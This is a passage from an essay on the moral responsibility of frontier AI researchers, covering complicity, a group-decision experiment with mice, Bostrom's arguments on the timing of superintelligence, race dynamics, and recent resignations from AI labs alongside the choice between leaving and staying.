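Lepora and Goodin would probably count the chief scientist as one of the main wrongdoers rather than an accomplice, even if a deputy would have made the same decisions, because planning the wrong matters separately from being essential to it. The pretraining researcher comes next, and her purpose could matter as much as her skill. Two researchers who wrote equally useful code would deserve different amounts of blame if one wanted the lab to rush and the other had argued for more testing.

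The engineer's contribution is small but real, and it can change with her circumstances. If she is alone on the night shift when the model starts doing something dangerous, and only she can cut the power, her decision briefly matters more than any of her colleagues'.

The safety researcher's share of responsibility is the hardest to judge. Her work may prevent some of the harm, but executives may also use her test results to justify a release they would otherwise have had to postpone. Lepora and Goodin think a person can be complicit and still be right to take part. They discuss aid agencies in the camps for Rwandan refugees in 1994, which fed people who would otherwise have starved but also fed the killers who controlled the camps. Whether the agencies should have stayed depended on how much good they did and what else they could have done. Whether the safety researcher should take part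 depends on the same things, and her job title alone doesn't justify it.

These factors give some support to the idea that a few people bear unusual responsibility for AI, though not for the usual reason. A chief scientist can be far more responsible than an engineer because of what each decided, knew and wanted, even if neither could change when advanced AI arrives.

### An experiment with mice

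Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people behave worse when a bad outcome no longer depends on them alone. They recruited 252 people in Bonn, mostly students. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to let a mouse die for €10 or save it and get nothing, the same choice as in Falk and Szech's 2013 experiment. The other 128 were in groups of eight, with eight mice to a group, and everyone chose at the same time. Each person who chose the money received €10, and all eight mice died if at least one person in the group chose it.

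Among people deciding alone, 46.0% chose the money. In the groups, 58.6% did, and all 16 groups lost all their mice. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died anyway, so the experiment saved some of them, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

The rule explains most of the difference in deaths. If people in groups had behaved like people deciding alone, the chance that all eight would refuse the money would have been 0.54 to the eighth power, or about 0.7%, so nearly every group would still have lost its mice. The evidence that groups weaken people's morals is the rise in the share who took the money, from 46.0% to 58.6%, which is only just statistically significant. But Falk and colleagues found a larger rise in a second experiment, where participants could take €10 or let €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. In that experiment, 39.7% took the money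 when deciding alone and 58.3% did in groups.

People's beliefs about whether their own choice would decide the outcome seem to explain much of this. Those who thought the other seven were more likely to refuse the money were less likely to take it themselves. The median participant in the mouse groups put the chance that all seven others would refuse at about 10%, but given how people actually chose, it was about 0.2%. When the charity groups chose again after learning how the first round ended, the share taking the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone.

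So some people behaved well partly because they overestimated their own importance. Researchers who come to believe, even correctly, that they are replaceable might likewise become less careful. But Falk and colleagues estimated that about 14% of people in the experiment's mouse groups would have refused the money whatever they expected the others to do.

The rule that one person is enough fits a race between labs better than a research team. If any one of eight labs could release a dangerous system, refusals by the other seven achieve little. But when a team needs all its members, one refusal can stop the work, and each member is as pivotal as each of the four rescuers who were the miners' only hope.

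## Is it wrong to hasten advanced AI, and what must a researcher know to be blamed?

The people in the mouse experiment knew which choice did harm, but researchers who hasten advanced AI can't be as sure that they are doing harm. Someone who hastens it deserves blame only if its earlier arrival is worse, or at least if she should have expected it to be.

### The case for speed

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today would probably gain from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) fairly soon. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including old age. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a heart patient who is considering a dangerous operation and will die before long without it. He rejects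 the comparison with Russian roulette, because anyone who declines to play that is safe.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If everyone kept a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying, the average would be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%.

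That figure depends on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Few people are choosing between having advanced AI now and never having it, and a researcher can at most make it arrive a little earlier or later.

Greater wealth strengthens the case for speed. If life after superintelligence were twice as good, and not just 20 years longer, Bostrom's acceptable risk would rise from 33% to 67%. People who are poor, ill or old have less to lose and more to gain, so anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should want superintelligence sooner.

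### The case for delay

Delay is useful if people spend the time making AI safer. Researchers still don't know how to make very powerful systems reliably do what people want, a problem called alignment. Governments also need time to pass laws and hire people who can enforce them.

In Bostrom's more detailed model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year, the best time to launch is about eight months after launching becomes possible. If it starts at 50% instead, the best wait is more than nine years. If safety research makes no progress, waiting only leads to more deaths, and if it moves very fast, a short wait is enough.

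This model probably makes short delays look too expensive. Everyone in it has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which gives the right average of 40 years but implies over 500,000 deaths a day, about three times the real number. At that death rate, with the risk falling by a tenth a year, waiting pays only if the risk starts above about 19%. With the real death rate, the same formula gives about 6%. (The difference shrinks for long delays, because people now alive will die at higher rates as they age.)

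Bostrom also thinks some delays are worth much more than others, because safety researchers would learn most in the first months after a superintelligent system existed, when they could study it directly. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then be ready to pause before using it widely. On this view, a researcher may do good by speeding up the work now but does harm by rushing the final release. But she can't make the later pause happen. Bostrom says whichever company leads is only a few months ahead, which leaves it little time to pause before a rival catches up.

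### How much safety a day must buy

Suppose advanced AI would prevent every death. One day's delay then costs 170,000 lives. There are about 8.2 billion people, so the delay pays for people now alive only if it cuts the chance of everyone's death by more than

170,000 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.00002, or about 0.002 percentage points.

Someone who puts the risk at 10% should want to wait a year if safety research in that time would lower it by more than about 0.76 percentage points, to below about 9.2%.

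Whether it is wrong to hasten advanced AI depends heavily on what AI can do and whose lives count. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström cites an older estimate by Bostrom that at least 10 million billion people could still be born on Earth. If each of them counts as much as a living person, almost any gain in safety justifies a delay.

| Assumption | Break-even for one day | Break-even for one year |
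|---|---|---|
| AI prevents all deaths, and only living people count | 0.002 points | 0.76 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.0002 points | 0.08 points |
| AI prevents all deaths, but extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive | 0.0002 points | 0.08 points |
| AI prevents all deaths, and 10 million billion future people count equally | 0.000000002 points | 0.0000006 points |

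These figures count all deaths equally, but most people who die today are old. If AI would give them 10 more years on average, while a catastrophe would take 40 years from the average person, the break-even for one day falls to about 0.0005 points. Greater wealth would raise the break-even. Even if AI prevented no deaths, making everyone's life 10% better would give a break-even of about 0.0006 points a day.

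The last row of the table also leaves out what AI might do for future people. Superintelligence could help to prevent nuclear war or an engineered plague. If such dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and AI would end them, then a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points, even for someone who cares mainly about the distant future. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed these two kinds of risk and was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent from AI. He found that selfish decision-makers should accept even more risk.

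Critics attacked Bostrom's paper for counting only living people. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected that it ignores future generations and what living people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. A commenter on the paper pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality.

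Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the living-only view all things considered and was working out the implications of one part of a fuller view. Another commenter doubted that people care as much about the distant future as the critics suppose, citing a survey in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked plainly. People's preferences may therefore favour speed more than Häggström expects, though probably not at a risk near 97%.

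### Less careful rivals

Many people at frontier labs defend moving fast by saying that a less responsible company would otherwise build advanced AI first. This argument is about who builds it, but a lab that hurries for this reason may also affect how soon it is built.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful lab would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival a 20% chance, and that each is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 15%. If the careful lab speeds up and raises its chance of winning to 60%, the overall risk falls to 14%. But if speeding up also brings advanced AI a year sooner, and so loses a year of safety research that would have cut both labs' risks by a tenth, the overall risk rises to 15.6%, even though the careful lab is more likely to win. That increase of 0.6 points is still below the yearly break-even of 0.76, so people now alive might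 gain from the speed-up if AI prevented all deaths. Someone who gives much weight to future people would call the speed-up a mistake.

William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, sets conditions for using this argument. Saunders worked for three years on OpenAI's teams for making advanced AI safe, and later resigned. He thinks a lab in a race should write down in advance what would make it stop, keep checking how close its rivals are, estimate how much worse it would be if they won, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. A rival may be close behind only because it copies the leader, and then it might never overtake. In that case, a careful lab in the lead speeds up its rival by speeding up its own work.

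### Risk without consent

Even a gamble with good odds may be wrong if the people it endangers haven't agreed to it. Häggström imagines a taxi approaching a drawbridge that has begun to open. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first, and they would refuse.

Two of Saunders's principles apply here. People making such decisions should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority possible, and include people with no money or power at stake. They should also impose no significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater. Saunders suggests that benefits perhaps ten times as large as the harms would leave enough room for error, and he thinks even a 1-in-1,000 chance of doom is probably too high. With a tenfold margin, bringing AI forward by a day would be acceptable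 only if it added less than 0.0002 points to the risk, rather than less than 0.002.

One reply is that all large technologies impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Aircraft sometimes crash into houses, and power stations pollute the air of people who don't buy their electricity. If every person had a veto, nobody could build either. Häggström accepts this and asks for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and, before anyone builds superintelligence, the consent of a solid majority of the world's population rather than of everyone.

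The comparison with aircraft also has limits. After a crash, investigators can find the fault and the airline can compensate families, but nobody could do either after human extinction. Taking a risk repeatedly also increases the total chance of disaster. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction to continue developing AI. Häggström warns against accepting such a risk for each new model. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

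The nearest precedent is the first nuclear test in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Saunders thinks their calculations ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt and made the test acceptable. Häggström is less convinced, and quotes the report in which the physicists judged ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". Saunders and Häggström both think the evidence about AI is weaker than a physicist's calculation.

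A supporter of speed can answer that delay also endangers people without their consent. A cancer patient whom an earlier AI would have cured never agreed to wait. The strength of this answer depends on whether failing to save people is as bad as putting them in danger, which Williams and the utilitarians disagreed about in George's case. If putting people in danger is worse, as most people believe, the objection about consent still counts against hastening AI, though it needn't outweigh every benefit. The objection applies more strongly to the executives who decide on a release than to a researcher who makes the model somewhat better.

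### What a researcher could have foreseen

If the star whose exit would delay the field by 1.6 days stays, she brings advanced AI forward by that much. If AI would prevent every death, she saves about 270,000 lives. If a year's delay would have cut the chance of everyone's death by one percentage point, she also causes about 360,000 deaths on average. Under these assumptions she does harm on balance, but a modest change in either would reverse that result, and she can't measure how delay affects the risk. If she deserves blame only when she knows she is doing harm on balance, she will probably never deserve it.

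Most accounts of blame require less than that. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that developers are responsible for outcomes they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they neither foresaw nor intended them. They are writing about civilian AI that armed groups adopt, but the principle is general. Suppose someone has secretly built a machine that kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you do so by chance, you help cause a death, but nobody could blame you. But if you throw a rock at someone's head, you are to blame for the injury even if you refused to think about where the rock would land.

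By this standard, blame depends partly on when the work was done. The transformer's inventors could hardly have foreseen in 2017 how much their design would shorten AI timelines. But a researcher who makes frontier models more efficient to train in 2026 can easily foresee that others will use the savings to build more capable models. She can also foresee that some of those models might be dangerous, since her employer may well have warned investors of that risk.

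A researcher may not be able to foresee that an earlier date for advanced AI will be worse. But people can deserve blame for taking a serious risk without good reason, even if they didn't expect harm. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done wrong. So the researcher's blame depends on whether she had good enough reason to think the benefits of an earlier date justified the danger. Trusilo and Danks add that developers may reduce their responsibility by taking steps against the harm, such as testing a system with people from different backgrounds and monitoring how customers use it. A researcher who did this would have a better defence than a colleague who did the same technical work and ignored the danger.

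### What lab researchers say they believe

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would amplify every other danger, or that AI would develop faster than institutions could respond.

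The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found by searching for papers on self-improving AI and through personal contacts. Only seven of the 25 participants worked at a frontier lab at the time, and four more had done so before. Participants who named something as a severe risk also did not necessarily expect a catastrophe. The study is therefore good evidence that informed researchers take this danger seriously, but it is a poor guide to how many do.

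In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, agreed that its staff sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

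Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that concern generally rises with seniority. Marks added that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible companies. Safety researcher Paul Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually but now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

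These warnings are probably sincere. Some critics suspect that such warnings are meant to advertise how powerful the technology is, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, but telling the public that the company has no plan for its most dangerous product would be an odd way to attract investors. The warnings are weaker evidence of what other staff believe, because all three men work on safety, which attracts people who are already worried.

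### Belief, disagreement and blame

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found Hubinger's and Marks's replies more shocking than the resignation. Many people will share his reaction. In law, recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, while negligence means taking such a risk without noticing it when one should have. Lawyers generally treat recklessness as worse. A researcher who believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and speeds it up for the money, is more to blame than a colleague who never thought about the risk.

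But a researcher's blame depends largely on what exactly she believes. Hubinger's 10% is an estimate of the total risk, and she could think it would be 10% whether superintelligence arrived in 2028 or in 2030. She would then have no reason to think that hastening it does harm, although she might still think that nobody should build it. She is more to blame if she believes that her own work adds to the danger. Hubinger's job is to reduce the danger, and if his team does more for safety than for speed, his 10% estimate is a reason to do that job.

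Blaming researchers for their stated beliefs could also teach them to keep quiet. Holding them responsible for what they could have foreseen partly prevents this, because that responsibility doesn't depend on what they say.

A researcher who believes that rivals are less responsible may be less to blame, since she may sincerely think she is making the world safer. But that belief is convenient for anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job. A researcher who relies on it should therefore be able to say what evidence she has about the rivals, as Saunders recommends, and what would change her mind.

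Experts disagree about the risk. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. The Pentagon rejected the September extinction warning, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. In interviews with Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical than lab researchers that AI progress would become explosive. Lab researchers see the newest systems first, but people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to join labs, and labs benefit when investors expect it too. Academics said that their own field rewards scepticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crackpot.

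This disagreement excuses researchers less than it might seem to. Suppose half the experts put the chance of extinction at 10% and the other half at 0.1%, and a researcher can't tell who is right. She could reasonably estimate the chance at about 5%, which amounts to 410 million deaths on average. She can't treat the risk as zero just because some experts think it is close to zero.

Expert disagreement is a better excuse when it is about whether delaying AI would help. A researcher who has read Bostrom and his critics, and honestly concludes that curing dying people sooner outweighs the added risk, may be wrong without deserving much blame. But a researcher who tells her friends that the risk is 10%, and has never asked whether her own project raises it, can't excuse herself by saying that experts disagree.

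## Should a worried researcher leave, or stay and speak?

On the earlier assumptions, an average researcher's exit would delay advanced AI by only about 80 minutes. If a researcher concludes that her work makes a catastrophe more likely, her choice between leaving and staying therefore depends mostly on what she could do by staying and what her resignation might achieve besides that delay.

### Joseph Rotblat

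The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb, because he feared that Hitler would get one first and hoped that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using his. At Los Alamos in March 1944, he heard the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had given up on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave, as he recalled forty years later in the article extracted in *Rotblat Account*.

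The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily showed that agents had made up the conversations in it. The chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anybody why he was leaving. The official reason for his departure was worry about his wife, who was still in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

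The project went on without him. The United States tested a bomb less than seven months later and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks after that. According to *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of him, Rotblat was the only scientist who left on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Tens of thousands of people worked on the project, so the loss of one physicist's labour would hardly have mattered. The order to keep quiet kept his exit from having much effect in any other way, because colleagues who had joined for the same reason never heard that he thought it no longer applied.

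Some of Rotblat's colleagues might have listened to him. When he asked scientists why they had stayed, most said they were curious whether their calculations were right, and wanted to see the test before debating the bomb's use. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

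Rotblat had far more influence later. He helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. Quitting the Manhattan Project probably helped his credibility, but at Pugwash he met former colleagues who had stayed and come to share his concern. His campaign took decades, and a researcher who expects superintelligence within a few years can't count on having that long.

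### Two departures from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He ended by asking lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

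"It's happening anyway" is a version of the replacement excuse. Coxon answered that people inside the labs could help change the conditions of the race, so they shouldn't treat its continuation as something that has nothing to do with them. He didn't claim that his colleagues were irreplaceable or ask them all to quit.

Coxon's warning was more a forecast than a report of wrongdoing. According to *Scoop*, an interview for Axios (Mills, 2026), Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected that it would, reasoning that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

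Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits the company with sincere motives, valuable alignment research and some recent sacrifices, including a delay to its next frontier pretraining run. But Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race a good deal by pushing the frontier itself, giving Chinese labs a better model to distil, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google.

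Zarkesh argues that good intentions made this easier. If employees think their lab is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and so do the compromises that requires. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. This reasoning also gives Anthropic's staff an incentive to think badly of OpenAI, because the more charitably they view it, the harder it is to defend their own speed.

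Rotblat and Zarkesh had similar reasons for doubt. Both had joined a race partly because they worried about who else might win it, and both came to see the other side as less of a threat. Zarkesh had noticed that rival labs were coming to share many of Anthropic's worries. Coxon also told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. But Germany had abandoned its bomb, while Anthropic's rivals are still building frontier models, so a researcher could decide that she had been unfair to OpenAI and still reasonably prefer that Anthropic lead.

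### What a resignation can achieve

Coxon's posts had more than 115 million views within a day or so. By 13 September they had 169 million, 28 times the audience for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Leike had jointly led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, while Coxon was 27 and in about his fifth month at a new job. The publicity a resignation gets evidently doesn't depend much on how hard the researcher is to replace.

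View counts don't show that anybody changed their mind. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, but Sanders was already calling for AI regulation. According to paddo, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei mostly agreed with Coxon but then published a plan for continuing to build AI.

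A resignation can also inform the public, even if it reveals no secrets. It is evidence that someone who has seen the work up close takes the danger seriously enough to give something up to say so. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep). He pointed out to Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation, which counters the suspicion that talk of extinction is advertising. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too.

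Vague warnings are less useful than specific ones. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026 with a letter saying that the world was "in peril" from several connected crises. Global News reported that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that he wanted to take a degree in poetry. Landymore, writing for Futurism, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma may not have meant it as a public warning, since he wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he hadn't expected so many people to share it. But readers couldn't tell which of Anthropic's decisions he thought were wrong, so they could hardly press the company to change them.

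People who have left can also contradict their old employer more freely. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a television interview in which Amodei insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic. Coxon publicly rejected that interpretation almost at once, whereas a current employee would have had to contradict their own chief executive to do so.

It is harder to tell whether resignations set an example. Zarkesh had already quit when Coxon posted, so Coxon can't have prompted that departure, though he may have made it easier for Zarkesh to speak. In a letter that came out eleven weeks later, Zarkesh mentioned "recent events" as a reason for writing.

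A researcher can resign from a job only once, and her inside knowledge soon goes out of date. If Shlegeris is right that insiders are only about 2.5 months ahead, most of the useful secrets Zarkesh knew in August were no longer secret by the end of November. Zarkesh's knowledge of how people at Anthropic justify their decisions will probably stay relevant for longer.

### The case for staying

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks warned the public about extinction while staying at Anthropic. Nolan thought their support distinguished Coxon's resignation from earlier ones. A sceptic could dismiss Coxon as a newcomer who hadn't liked the job, but would find it harder to dismiss the head of the company's alignment science. Hubinger and Marks also reached a much larger audience because Coxon had just quit. A resignation may therefore do more good if some of the people who agree with it stay.

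Safety researchers have practical reasons to stay as well. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2023 and substantially updated in 2024, lists better models, more compute and stronger collaborators among the advantages of doing safety research inside a lab. A careful lab can also set a standard for others. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a responsible scaling policy, which tied the development of more capable models to safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks within about a year.

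That example has become less encouraging. Zarkesh points out that Anthropic has since removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. A researcher who joined because of that commitment has lost one of her reasons for being there.

Employees can also influence a lab by objecting to what it does. 80,000 Hours thinks this often makes no difference and shouldn't be a main reason to take a job. But its more recent guide, *What should you do next?*, reports that OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities got clarifications and commitments. The guide also warns lab staff that their influence "may disappear soon". If AI takes over most of the research, executives will have less reason to care whether a researcher objects or quits, so the warning is an argument for acting soon rather than for staying.

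Some people stay because they hope a careful lab will get far enough ahead to slow down when it matters. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, grants that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy and that the company has probably improved its competitors' safety practices. But CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to amount to less than a month when the time comes to pause. If Bostrom is right that safety researchers would learn most in the first months with a superintelligent system, even a few weeks could be valuable, though that would still be a small benefit compared with years of helping to speed up the race.

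A researcher can think she should work at a lab without believing that it does more good than harm. The lab will exist whether she stays or goes, so she might wish nobody had founded it and still think her job makes it less dangerous. As with the replacement excuse, she has to ask who would otherwise do the job, and whether she would be more useful elsewhere.

So8res says that companies building superintelligence because they think they can do it more safely than their rivals must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that force this choice on them. This condition seems fair for employees too, in proportion to their influence. Someone who stays because the race is unavoidable, but does nothing to change that, is justifying her choice by a situation she helps to maintain.

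### Capabilities researchers and safety researchers

As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours suggests avoiding work whose main effect is to bring transformative AI closer, as long as nobody knows how to make it safe. It thinks this rules out most jobs at frontier labs, including many in marketing and product design, though it allows exceptions. It considers scaling up models the work that speeds up AI most, with fine-tuning and building applications contributing less. That ranking is from August 2024, a month before o1 showed how much training after the initial stage could add, so it probably understates the effect of such training today.

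Suppose that a year's delay would cut the risk of everyone's death by one percentage point. An average capabilities researcher who left the field would delay AI by 80 minutes and so cut the risk by about 0.00015 points. Now suppose that a lab's 100 safety researchers together lower the risk by 0.1 points, or 0.001 points each, and that if one left, others would make up for 70% of her work. Her exit would raise the risk by 0.0003 points, twice as much as the capabilities researcher's exit would lower it.

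The 0.1-point figure is invented, and some safety research may lower the risk by much less or raise it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Researchers generally count it as an alignment technique, but it also made models more useful and arguably sped up the field. A safety researcher whose work mostly helps her lab release products sooner is in much the same position as a capabilities researcher.

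A capabilities researcher who leaves loses a large income and some say in how the lab builds its models. A safety researcher who leaves loses money too, but she may also lose access to unreleased models that she can't study anywhere else. So a worried capabilities researcher usually has less reason to stay than a worried safety researcher.

She could also move to safety research at the same lab. Zarkesh reports that Anthropic has moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. She would keep her access and her ability to raise concerns internally, and she would stop contributing directly to the work that worries her. This option is worse if she has little talent for safety research or if the lab hires someone else to do her old job.

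What people do after leaving can matter more than the resignation. Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027. Someone who leaves a frontier lab to do the same work at a rival achieves much less, unless the rival is more careful.

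### Money and self-deception

A worried researcher who stays may be fooling herself about her reasons. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic might go public at a valuation approaching $2 trillion, which would make a stake of a thousandth of one percent worth nearly $20 million. Because shares vest over several years, employees can also gain by putting off a decision, and 80,000 Hours has found that some stay longer than they think they should.

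Shares can bias a researcher even if, as some employees say of themselves, she never thinks about the share price when she argues for caution. A better defense of holding shares is that they are only one source of bias, and perhaps a smaller one than having friends and colleagues who all believe in the company. If so, turning them down would remove only part of the problem. Shares can even make a researcher more persuasive inside the company, because she can tell colleagues that the caution she recommends would cost her money too.

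An employee might also accept the shares for altruistic reasons, since she could give the money to safety research or to the poor. But how much she can donate then depends on the company's success, so she still has a conflict of interest. A binding pledge to donate most of her shares would make her less likely to act out of greed, though it wouldn't make her indifferent to the share price. She could leave more easily if she kept her spending low enough to live on an ordinary salary.

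Zarkesh's account is mostly about this kind of bias. People who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful, and a bias is hard to notice when intelligent colleagues share it. Zarkesh was questioning Anthropic's impact before leaving, but recognised the extent of the motivated reasoning only afterwards.

People who leave have biases too. Someone who has given up a prestigious job has a reason to believe that leaving was necessary. Zarkesh also spent the following three months talking to people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, who may share assumptions. Coxon is a somewhat better witness on this point, because he reached his conclusion while he still had a financial reason to stay.

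A researcher who stays can take the precaution of deciding in advance what would make her quit. Rotblat was working on the bomb because of the German threat, so he could recognise when that reason disappeared. A condition like "I'll stay as long as we're more responsible than our competitors" is much easier to reinterpret to justify staying. She could instead choose something she can check, such as whether the lab delays a release when its own tests go badly, and tell a friend outside the industry what she has decided.

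### Legal protection for people who speak

Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. As 80,000 Hours notes, the agreements also prevented people from admitting they had signed one. Like Rotblat, those who signed couldn't properly explain why they had left. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry.

California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI companies, took effect in January 2026. It bars these companies from punishing some employees for making certain reports, or from using a contract to stop them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring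 more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

If an employee sues, she must show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same without the report. The largest developers must also let these employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, and send monthly updates on what they are doing about those dangers.

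The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so Hubinger would probably qualify, but a pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not. It also applies only to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority to deal with the problem, so it doesn't cover posts on X.

Whistleblower law would have been a poor fit for Coxon's thread even if he had worked on safety, because he was warning about the direction of the whole industry and had no specific violation to report. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and racing to build superintelligence isn't illegal. The law is most useful to someone who knows, for example, that her lab has hidden a dangerous incident. It also doesn't compensate someone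 who simply resigns and loses her unvested shares.

### Should people at frontier labs face stigma?

Some critics of the labs think that people who build frontier AI should face the kind of public disapproval that tobacco executives do, especially if they keep making AI more capable while saying it might kill everyone. Friends would stop congratulating them on their jobs, and universities would stop inviting them to recruit students.

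Stigma could affect many more people than a resignation does. A graduate who would be embarrassed to say where she works might accept a lower salary elsewhere. Bartling and Özdemir's experiments suggest that a clear norm might also make people less willing to use the replacement excuse.

Stigma against working at AI labs would probably drive out the most conscientious people first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees are worried about catastrophe. If stigma leads half of them to quit, but only 5% of the others, the lab loses 140 people and the worried share of its staff falls from 20% to about 12%. If the lab then fills the vacancies with people who aren't worried, the share falls to 10%.

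A supporter of stigma could answer that the 100 worried people who left weren't achieving much and had made the lab look more responsible than it was. Whether that is true depends on what they were doing. Losing 100 people who were building larger models is very different from losing 100 who were testing them for dangerous behaviour, and the public is unlikely to know which kind left.

Shame might also make the remaining staff more defensive. If Zarkesh is right that altruistic people already find it painful to question their work, public contempt could give them another reason to avoid it and to stay among colleagues who approve of them. In the letter, Zarkesh instead praises readers' motives before criticising what they do. Nobody has tested which approach changes more minds at a frontier lab.

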